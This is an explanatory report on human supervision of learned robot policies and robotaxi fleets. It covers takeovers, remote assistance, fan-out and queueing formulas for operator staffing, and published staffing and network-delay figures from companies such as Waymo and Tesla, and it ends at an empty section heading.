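# Human oversight of learned robot policies and the staffing it requires

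## What a learned robot policy is and what its human supervisors do

A learned policy is a program, trained on data rather than written by hand, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next actions. Such programs now control robotaxis, warehouse arms and a growing number of humanoids. People still supervise most of these robots. Some steer the robot directly, some answer its requests for advice remotely, some watch with a stop button in reach, and others reset the scene after a failure. How many people a fleet needs, and how fast they must act, depends on how learned policies work and how they fail.

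### From camera images to movements

Many recent robot arms and humanoids run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot data, so that its knowledge of objects and words carries over to physical control. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A | o), where o is the observation, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. A = [a₁, a₂, …, a_H] is an "action chunk", the next H small movements. The robot carries out some or all of a chunk, then the model computes another from new images, as *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, describes.

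GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds and issues 120 actions per second, so each chunk covers roughly an eighth of a second. That is too fast for anyone to approve each movement, so people supervise what the robot does over seconds or minutes.

Training usually begins with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, a computer records the images and movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the images. The VLA π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of such recordings. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a known weakness of copying demonstrations, which is that small prediction errors add up until the robot reaches a situation that the recordings don't cover.

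Trial and error fills part of that gap. In RECAP, a method that Kadam and Parsa review, the model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections, with each action scored by how much better or worse than expected it turned out. On the hardest of its tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. *BEE* (2026), which describes another such method, calls human corrections indispensable because free experimentation on real hardware is expensive.

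In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a policy that had only copied examples packaged a phone successfully in about 2% of trials. It succeeded in 51% of trials after learning from the experience of 4 robots, and in 98% (118 of 120) after learning from 96 robots. Even at that success rate, sixty arms that each packed one phone a minute would produce about one failure a minute for people to handle.

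### Why these robots need a different kind of supervision

A conventional factory arm repeats motions that an engineer specified, in a workspace that the engineer arranged, so the engineer can list the likely faults (a missing part, a jammed gripper) and attach a sensor and a response to each. Nobody can draw up such a list for a learned policy. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), notes that an object's shape or position, the lighting and even the phrasing of an instruction can disrupt a vision-language-action (VLA) model's performance in ways its designers may be unable to anticipate. OpenVLA and π0 both solved more than 90% of the tasks in a standard simulated test, but Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The standard test had not revealed this weakness.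 It may be shrinking, since a later model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

A learned policy may also keep moving smoothly while it is failing, so a supervisor cannot take steady motion as evidence that the job is going well. For example, if a warehouse arm drops a bottle beside the shipping box it is packing, it may still move to the box, open its gripper and go back for the next bottle. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) attributes this to training, because imitating demonstrated actions does not teach a model whether its own attempt will succeed. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each action it chooses, and Godwin tested whether low probabilities identified the attempts that would fail. They scored 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Retraining on the outcomes of past attempts raised the score to 0.73, but the share of tasks completed fell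 from 58% to 55%. These results cover one model on one simulated benchmark. Other signals predict failure better, so developers build failure detectors, which are separate software that monitors a policy and raises an alarm.

Some failures are easier to see. Agia distinguishes erratic behavior, in which the robot's planned movements contradict each other from one moment to the next, from consistent behavior that makes no progress, such as stalling in place. Erratic behavior calls for a fast response because the robot may hit something, while a stalled robot can usually wait.

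Finally, every robot running the same model has the same flaws. Hoque and colleagues define a robot fleet as a set of independent robots that execute one shared policy in separate surroundings. If that policy mishandles a new type of bottle, every arm that receives the bottle is likely to mishandle it, perhaps within the same hour, and the people on duty face many failures at once. Programmed robots also share code, but an engineer can usually trace a fault to a line and correct it, whereas Agia describes how hard it is to establish why a learned policy failed. Sharing a policy also has a benefit, because a correction to one robot can become training data for all of them.

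### What the people do, from most control to least

With *teleoperation*, a remote person directly controls the robot's movements, often through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. In our bottle example, the operator lowers the gripper, closes it on the bottle and carries the bottle to the box. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training policies on a group of real robots, reports that becoming a skilled teleoperator often takes weeks or months of training, including learning habits such as slowing the arm before inserting a test tube. The equivalent for vehicles is remote driving, in which a person outside the car performs the whole driving task. The standards body SAE does not regard this as real automated driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

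A *takeover* is the moment control passes from the policy to a person. The policy does most of the job, and the person steps in for part of it. In the system described in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator takes control by holding a trigger on a hand controller and gives it back by letting go. When the operator presses the trigger, the software first aligns the controller's position with the gripper's so that the arm does not jump to match the operator's hand. An operator who sees the bottle slip can hold the trigger, recover the bottle and let go of the trigger, and the policy carries on with the next bottle. The handover also has to cancel the actions the policy has already planned. In HELP, the robot's computer deletes the remaining actions of the current chunk before it accepts the person's commands.

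In *remote assistance*, a remote person answers a question or suggests a path, and the robot's own software controls the movement. The picking arm might send a picture of the scene, and the assistant might mark where the bottle lies or choose to skip it. The software then works out the motion. The industry group AVSC (2023) defines the practice for automated vehicles as guidance from a remote location without direct control. The trucking company Aurora (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its truck follows a suggestion only if the software finds a safe way to do so. One company can combine several levels of control. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistance staff advise its robotaxis without steering them, but that a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could also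 move a stopped vehicle.

A person who *watches with a stop button* can stop a movement but not steer it. Here the watcher stops the arm before it drops a second bottle onto the first, and someone else must then rearrange the scene. The job takes little manual work but a lot of attention. Watchers can improve with experience. Zhai and colleagues put one person on the floor among the robots with a portable keyboard that could interrupt any of them and call a teleoperator, and they found that this person learned to tell when the policy was about to fail.

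The remaining work comes after the attempt. Someone has to pick up the bottle, wipe the table if the bottle broke, and return the scene to a state from which the arm can start again. HELP locks the robot while a person does this. Someone must also record what happened. The simplest label marks each attempt as a success or a failure, which is enough to train SAFE's failure detector. Zhai and colleagues use a finer scale on which zero is the starting scene, positive numbers mean progress, and negative numbers mean that things are worse than at the start, such as when the bottle is on the floor. This work shapes the next version of the policy rather than controlling the robot in the moment, and it takes hours that a count of takeovers leaves out.

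### Who starts an intervention

An intervention starts when a person notices a problem or the robot's software requests help. Hoque and colleagues call these arrangements human-gated and robot-gated, respectively. An intervention is human-gated if the watcher sees the bottle fall and reaches for the trigger. It is robot-gated if a gripper sensor detects that the fingers have closed on nothing and the software requests help.

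Person-started help catches failures that the software misses, but only if someone is watching. Hoque and colleagues argue that it does not scale to large fleets, because people tire and cannot concentrate on many robots at once. Robot-requested help frees the operator to serve other robots, but it fails when a robot needs help and does not request it. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, says that frequent calls to remote assistants are mainly a cost problem, whereas a vehicle that is "driving confused without realizing it" and does not call is a safety problem. Developers can combine both kinds of help. In HELP, both the person on the floor and a model that learned from that person's earlier decisions can trigger a takeover.

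An intervention rate is how often a person must act per robot-hour, task or mile. When the robot requests the interventions, a low rate may mean that its policy is capable or that it rarely detects its own failures. For autonomous vehicles on American roads, the rate isn't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene.

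### Where a robot can safely wait

How fast a person must respond depends on what the robot can do alone while it waits. A *minimal risk condition* is the safe state that a robot reaches by itself when it cannot continue. The term comes from driving, where BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot go on. A car parked at the curb, for example, needs no further decisions to stay there, so a remote assistant who takes five minutes to answer does little more than delay the passenger. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

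The right stopping place depends on the vehicle, the fault and the road. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which may do best to reach the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which may have to halt at once. Whether a stop in a traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition is disputed. An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a hypothetical car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but the wheels and brakes still work, and one would expect a well-designed system to leave the lane. The article proposes separate terms for the condition a system can attain and the condition it is expected to attain, because otherwise any stop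 would qualify by definition, however poor the design.

Regulators have so far kept the range of permitted stopping places wide. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The drafts use the term "mitigated" risk condition, and proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle at a full stop with the parking brake on, anywhere from its own lane to the nearest parking spot. Where the vehicle stops makes a large difference to staffing, because a car that blocks a lane needs a person soon.

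A walking robot carrying a crate may have no safe state in which to stop. It stays upright only through constant small corrections, so cutting its power makes it fall with the crate. Hoque and colleagues' simulations count both a humanoid's fall and a cube dropped from a robot hand as faults that only a human reset can clear. The robot could perhaps put the crate down and crouch, but that is a skilled movement and may depend on the policy that has just failed. The picking arm is between the car and the humanoid. It is bolted to the floor, so it can lock its joints and hold still for as long as necessary, but a suction gripper will drop the bottle if it loses power.

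### Counting operators

Robots per operator means the number of robots in service divided by the number of operators on duty at the same time. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That comes to about 43 vehicles per agent. The true ratio is lower whenever part of the fleet is off the road.

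A company employs many more remote operators than it has on duty at any one time. Aurora staffs its remote assistance around the clock in 12-hour shifts, and each specialist alternates between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. That averages 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes four employees, not counting cover for illness and vacation. If Waymo used the same rotation, which its published figures do not show, its 70 seats would require about 280 people, and the ratio would drop from 43 vehicles per operator on duty to 11 per operator employed. Comparing one company's on-duty ratio with another's employed ratio would therefore be off by a factor of four.

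Robots' waiting time also depends on whether operators share robots or each have their own. Suppose two people look after eight picking arms. If each person has four, and two arms in the same group each drop a bottle at the same time, one arm waits even if the other operator is free. In a shared pool, the free operator helps the second arm. Hoque and colleagues model such a pool, in which each person helps one robot at a time and software sends whoever is free to the robot with the highest priority. But the operator may never have seen that robot or its surroundings, and then needs time to understand the scene. That time reduces fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can keep working, and makes other robots wait longer.

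## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

A staffing estimate starts from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs a person again, and interaction time is how long a person spends on one robot each time it needs help. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah combined them into a formula for fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

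Suppose a picking arm packs bottles for three minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its fan-out, the number of such arms one operator can supervise, is (3 + 1) / 1 = 4. The operator helps arm A in the first minute, arm B in the second, arm C in the third and arm D in the fourth, and by then arm A needs help again. With a fifth arm, some arm would always be waiting. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived the formula from the share of the operator's attention that each robot needs. Here each arm needs one minute in four, so four arms take up all of the operator's time.

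A longer neglect time raises fan-out but does not always raise output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. If the arms ran at half speed and went six minutes between problems, fan-out would rise from 4 to 7, but the seven slow arms would pack the same number of bottles as the four fast ones.

Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable work. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while also attending to a second robot and arithmetic problems. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that took one instruction per intersection had dropped to nearly zero. A manager who accepts 40% can therefore assign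 more robots to each person than one who insists on 80%.

For mixed groups, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with the condition that each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to help all the others. If an operator supervises three of our arms and a humanoid that can work alone for only two minutes, the humanoid would stand idle for one minute in every round, because helping the three arms takes three minutes.

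### How well the formula predicts

Olsen and Wood reported the main early test in *Fan-out*. In their races, eight people each searched eight mazes for ten targets, with 18 simulated robots available. Some robots stopped at the first obstacle, some bounced off it, and some planned a path around it, but the controls were the same for all three types. They took the average number of robots in motion as the fan-out, which was 1.5 for the simplest robots, 2.9 for those that bounced and 5.1 for those that planned. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1.

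The researchers could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it is spent thinking. Instead they estimated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after each command by the fan-out. If the formula was right, the estimate should be the same for every robot type, since the controls were the same. The estimates were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, with no statistically significant difference. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised the estimate by 25% to 46%, as one would expect of a worse interface. These results are good evidence that the formula is consistent but weaker evidence that it can predict fan-out, because interaction time, one of its two inputs, was calculated from the formula itself.

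In another race, Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed. Fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but the implied interaction time also rose, from 2.5 to 3.5. This is probably because interaction includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation and planning a solution, as well as giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and Olsen and Goodrich suspected that understanding each new situation would limit fan-out most, however capable the robots were. An interaction time measured with one robot is therefore too short to use for a person supervising twenty.

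Crandall and colleagues ran a stricter test, using neglect and interaction times from 13 people to predict how long 24 others would take to complete a task with three simulated robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams that relied on the more demanding controls finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people parked robots in different parts of the maze and ignored those with no target nearby. People supervising picking arms couldn't do this if each arm had its own bottles to pack.

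More recent work finds that the formula is usually too optimistic. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues split neglect time into how long a robot can actually manage alone and how long the person believes it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two grows. Olsen and Wood had already seen this in their videotapes, where people redirected robots they did not trust long before the robots got stuck. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which the revised model predicted fan-out better than the older ones. A large gap between ability and trust seems likely for a learned policy because its failures are hard to foresee. A new version of the policy could double the real neglect time and still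 leave staffing unchanged until operators trust it.

### Time lost while robots wait

The formula also assumes that help starts the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each picking arm waits one minute before the operator turns to it, fan-out drops from 4 to 3 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 2.5.

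Cummings and Mitchell distinguish between a robot waiting in a queue because the operator is busy with another and a robot waiting because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. To measure both, they had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for the operator to realize they needed help. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to work out and send a solution.

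With these delays included, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that assisted the operator. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but people using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. With three people per version, the exact percentages are unreliable, but unnoticed problems caused more delay than the other sources at both workloads.

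Software can shorten this delay by choosing the robot for the operator. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the choices people made while managing a few robots. They then used the model to switch each operator automatically to the robot that operator would probably have picked from a larger group. The robots ran learned policies in a video-game maze. Twelve participants, each in charge of 12 robots, did significantly better with this help than without it. The gain depends on how well the software ranks the robots. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. Software that looks for lack of progress would keep presenting this robot to an operator who can do nothing for it.

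Even without any waiting, an operator at full fan-out is busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, our operator can handle 2.8 arms, so in practice two. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, the same limit would allow each vehicle about one minute of help per hour. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results also suggest that people may be more effective below their maximum load.

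### Treating requests as a queue

The waiting-time correction is rough. It counts each minute a robot waits as a minute of the operator's time, although the operator spends that minute helping another robot. It also does not show how the wait changes when a company adds an operator to a shared pool. Call centers have the same problem, and the mathematics they use also applies to robots that request help.

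The first step is to calculate the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the handling time. If 100 robots each request help every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes 60 seconds to handle, they generate 200 requests an hour, or 3.33 a minute, and keep 3.33 operators busy on average. Fan-out gives the same figure, because each robot needs one minute of work in every thirty, so one person can serve 30 robots, and 100 / 30 = 3.33.

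Handling time has to include all the work a robot creates, not only the time spent controlling it. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that staff had to load, receive, clean and sometimes rescue. On the paper's normalized daily scale, this support took about 29 minutes with one robot and 96 to 100 minutes with four. When the simulation added this work to the hospital staff's schedule, every robot fleet delivered late more often than people alone. With two robots, the rate of late or incomplete deliveries was 0.37 percentage points higher overall than with people alone, and 0.82 points higher for urgent items.

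An offered load of 3.33 means that three operators can never keep up and four can. How long robots wait with four depends on chance, because requests sometimes bunch together. The Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators of vehicles, gives the probability that a new request finds everyone busy. With A for the offered load and N for the number of operators:

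X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

probability of waiting = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X)

Each term in the lower line is the relative likelihood that a certain number of operators are busy: 1 for none, A for one, A²/2! for two, and so on. X covers every case in which all of them are busy, with or without a queue. For four operators, X is 30.9 and the other terms add up to 16.1, so the probability of waiting is 30.9 / 47.0 = 0.66. The average wait follows from it:

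average wait = probability of waiting × handling time / (N − A)

With four operators that is 0.66 × 60 / 0.67, or about 59 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other pools, including some for a fleet ten times as large.

| Robots | Operators on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 83% | 66% | 59 s | 47% |
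| 100 | 5 | 67% | 33% | 12 s | 14% |
| 100 | 6 | 56% | 15% | 3 s | 4% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 83% | 19% | 2 s | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 69% | 1% | under 0.1 s | almost none |

The fifth operator makes the largest difference. With four, an average of 3.3 robots are in the queue. A fifth cuts that to about 0.7, and a sixth cuts it by only about 0.5 more. Five operators may therefore be the sensible number for arms that can safely hold still, and they would also be just under the 70% limit. A sixth is worth paying for if a waiting robot blocks traffic or holds something it may drop. Even with six operators, about eight requests an hour would wait more than 30 seconds, so a pool of this kind cannot serve robots that need a person within a second or two.

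### Why larger fleets need fewer operators per robot

A fleet of 1,000 such robots has an offered load of 33.3. Ten separate groups of 100 robots, each with its own six operators, would need 60 people on duty. A single pool of operators for all 1,000 robots would need 39 for the same three-second average wait.

The saving arises because random variation in the number of requests grows more slowly than the average load. When requests are independent, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. With 100 robots, the average is 3.3 requests, give or take 1.8, so the company needs spare capacity of more than half the average load. With 1,000 robots, the average is 33.3, give or take 5.8, so the spare capacity needed is about a sixth of the average load. A fleet ten times larger therefore needs only about three times as much reserve to absorb the peaks.

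The limit on how busy operators can be reduces this gain. Forty operators serving a pool of 1,000 robots would be busy 83% of the time, as busy as the four who served 100 robots, though the robots would hardly wait at all. The company needs 48 operators to keep that figure below 70%. In a large pool, the staffing level therefore depends on operator fatigue rather than the queue, and a manager who looks only at waiting times will not see that the operators are too busy.

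### When many robots ask at once

The pooling gain holds only if one robot's request for help doesn't make another's more likely. This may not be true of robots that share a learned policy, since one new bottle design can stop many arms at once. A city-wide blackout can similarly cause many robotaxis to request help together. If all 1,000 robots requested help at once, each of the 40 operators would have 25 requests, and the last robot would wait 24 minutes.

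Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. He also considers an extreme case in which a government lockdown stops every vehicle on the road in Boston, about 147,000 at an average moment, and each needs a remote driver. Boston alone would then need nearly eight times as many operators as he calculated for the whole country. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's California test reports for 2018, so the national total is dated, but the comparison does not depend on its precision.

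Smaller clusters also matter. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support center in which one uncertain vehicle generates many tasks at once. The vehicle's software simulates several ways the next moments could unfold, and a different operator gives advice on each. In the paper's model of large batches, the number of operators must grow in proportion to the batch size to keep the risk of overload the same, so there is no square-root saving. In our example, if the 1,000 robots made the same number of requests but in moderate batches of ten, the typical fluctuation would rise from about 6 to about 14 requests in progress, and a reserve of seven operators would be far too small.

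A company can test whether requests are independent before it sets its staffing. If they are, the number arriving each minute should have a standard deviation of about the square root of the average. If the fleet's records show much more variation than that, Erlang C will underestimate the waits.

### An estimate for robots that are still learning

*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the human workload in robot training. A robot practices a hard task, such as putting a disk on a rod, and a second policy then undoes the result so that the robot can try again. When the undoing fails, the robot stops and a person restores the scene. Qiao and colleagues measured this recovery time for one robot on four tasks. The disk task needed 21 seconds of human recovery in 2,472 seconds of robot practice, and a test-tube task needed 42 seconds in 1,365.

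From these times they calculated how busy one operator would be with ten robots:

share of time busy = number of robots × intervention time / robot practice time

The result is 10 × 21 / 2,472 = 8.5% for the disk and 10 × 42 / 1,365 = 30.8% for the test tube, with the other two tasks in between. These percentages are the offered load for a single operator. Qiao and colleagues warn that such averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long robots wait. Under Erlang C, the probability of waiting for a single operator equals the offered load, so roughly three in ten test-tube alerts would arrive while the operator was busy, even though that person is free more than two-thirds of the time.

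The true load would probably be higher. The estimate comes from measuring one robot, so it leaves out the time a person needs to notice which of ten robots has stopped, walk over and understand the scene. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the longest delay came from failing to notice. The estimate also leaves out the 16 to 20 minutes a person spent demonstrating each task at the start, though ten robots learning the same task could share those demonstrations. It still suggests that one person could serve ten robots of this kind, because a robot that stops with a disk in its gripper loses only practice time while it waits.

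### From seats to employees

These calculations give the number of people on duty, not the number a company must hire. If a full-time employee spends about 35 hours a week on duty after accounting for vacation, illness and training, each seat filled for all 168 hours of the week requires 168 / 35 = 4.8 employees. This is more than the four per seat that Aurora's shift pattern implies, because it includes cover for absences.

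Six seats for 100 robots therefore require 29 employees. The fleet has almost 17 robots per operator on duty but only 3.4 per operator employed. For 1,000 robots, 48 seats require about 230 employees, or 4.3 robots per employee. If a robot costs less per year than a quarter of an operator's salary and overhead, supervision costs more than the robots do.

A company can save money by scheduling fewer operators in quiet hours, though the number needed falls proportionally less than demand. If the 100 robots made half as many requests at night, the load would fall to 1.67, but keeping the average wait to three seconds would still take four operators instead of six. A company with a small fleet gains more by sending its night requests to operators who also serve other sites, provided that they know its robots and the sites don't fail at the same time.

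## Robotaxis: remote assistants for a fleet of thousands

In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote agents on duty to support about 3,000 cars. The cars drove more than 4 million miles and completed more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seven companies replied to Senator Markey about their remote staff, and Waymo's letter was the most detailed.

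Learned models do most of the driving. In December 2025, Waymo described its software as built around one large model that interprets sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks a path before the car follows it. Waymo has not published how much of the system its engineers still write by hand.

### From the car's request to the agent's answer

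The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed alone. A typical case is a row of construction cones that leaves it unclear which lane is open. Simpler requests are about the cabin, such as whether a passenger is still inside or the seats are clean. No agent watches a car or group of cars in case something goes wrong.

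Dispatch software matches the request with a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Each agent's account opens only the tools that the agent has qualified to use. An agent qualified only for cabin checks cannot help a car past a fallen tree, so Waymo needs more agents in reserve than it would if all 70 could handle every request.

Waymo showed the remote agent's screen in a 2024 explainer. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, examine a three-dimensional map of the surroundings and rewind the recording. The agent may respond by choosing among a few options, such as which lanes the traffic cones close. The agent can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path around an obstacle.

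Other companies also keep the agent's choices narrow. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, the agent can approve the vehicle's proposed driving choices or suggest others. When a Motional robotaxi meets odd traffic controls at a pickup area, it stops and sends the agent a request that includes its own plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. Narrow questions are quick to answer, but they confine the agent to the problem the software has already identified.

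The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent's advice. Waymo says the advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's review, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. After answering, the agent returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a car in another city.

### When the software rejects advice, and when people do more than advise

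Like Aurora's trucks, Waymo's cars can reject a suggested path. Waymo describes a case where an agent proposed a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent again proposed merging, and the car merged.

This check works well when the car's sensors can reveal the mistake. It is probably weaker when the agent answers a question of interpretation, such as whether a sign applies. If the software sent the question because it could not answer it, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, makes a similar criticism, citing a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

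Waymo's Event Response Team, which is based in the US and handles crashes, consists of the company's most senior agents. They talk to passengers and police, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. They also have a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the team in the 70, so fewer than 70 people handle routine requests.

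Tesla goes further by letting remote operators drive the car directly if everything else fails. According to its letter, they first try advice and a changed route, then remote commands such as a short nudge forward or backward or a system reboot. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this because a car in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for a field worker or a first responder.

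An operator who controls the car directly can also cause a crash. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of four new Tesla crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, was formally classified as a remote operator collision. A low speed cap limits the damage, but the operator still sees the street only through cameras.

### How much the network delay matters

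Waymo's median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines. The table compares Waymo with the other companies that answered Markey. The delay figures come from the letters and from later correspondence that Markey's office published.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way network delay | Working hours |
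|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; event team can move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad), medians | 9-hour shifts |
| Tesla | Advise; drive directly at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours in the seat |
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Just under 7 hours of active work |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
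| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Zoox | Advise | Worst case 333 ms | Not stated |

Markey's office sees a safety risk in this spread, and particularly in Waymo's overseas centers. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote assistance. Waymo replies that network quality matters much more than distance, and that its agents don't help avoid collisions.

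Waymo has the stronger argument when it comes to advice. A car at 25 mph covers about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, but more than 350 feet in the ten seconds that an agent might spend studying the scene. Advice goes out of date mostly while the agent is thinking, so a faster network would barely help. The car's software protects it by checking the suggestion again at the moment of carrying it out.

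Delay matters a great deal in direct control because the operator is steering by an image that is already old. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car moves about 7 feet during a half-second round trip. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive at such speeds, and one of the two that gave no delay figures. It says its software checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

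### How many requests 70 agents could serve

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, but its other figures allow an estimate of the most requests that 70 agents could handle. The estimate assumes that any agent can take any request, that agents are busy no more than 70% of the time, and that the cars' 4 million weekly miles are spread evenly over the week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. At that 70% limit, an average of 49 of the 70 agents are working on a request at any moment.

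| Average handling time | Requests per hour | Requests per paid trip | Miles between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17,640 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 seconds | 5,880 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 2,940 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 588 | 0.25 | 40 |

With a pool this large, the queue formulas predict that fewer than one request in a hundred would wait, as long as requests arrive independently. The real capacity is lower. If cars drive twice the average distance in the evening rush and the number of agents stays at 70, the miles between requests must also double to keep the agents' workload the same. Dividing agents by qualification reduces capacity further.

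The ratio of 43 cars per agent shows little about how independent the cars are. Seventy agents would be enough if each car sent a short request every mile or two, and would also be a sensible number if the cars rarely needed help but sometimes needed a lot of it. The ratio does rule out people secretly driving or continuously watching the whole fleet.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, offers a historical comparison because its figures did become public. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that a car started a session about every four to five miles and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At those rates an assistant would have been busy between 30% (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%) of the time, and the upper end leaves little spare capacity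 for hours when cars need more help than usual.

By then Cruise was no longer carrying passengers in California. The state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and stopped on top of the person, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Transportation. General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. As the table shows, 70 agents, each taking 30 seconds per request, could serve Waymo's present mileage at about Cruise's 2023 request rate. Waymo's cars may well need help far less often, but the staffing figures cannot prove it.

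### A fleet that is growing faster than its published figures

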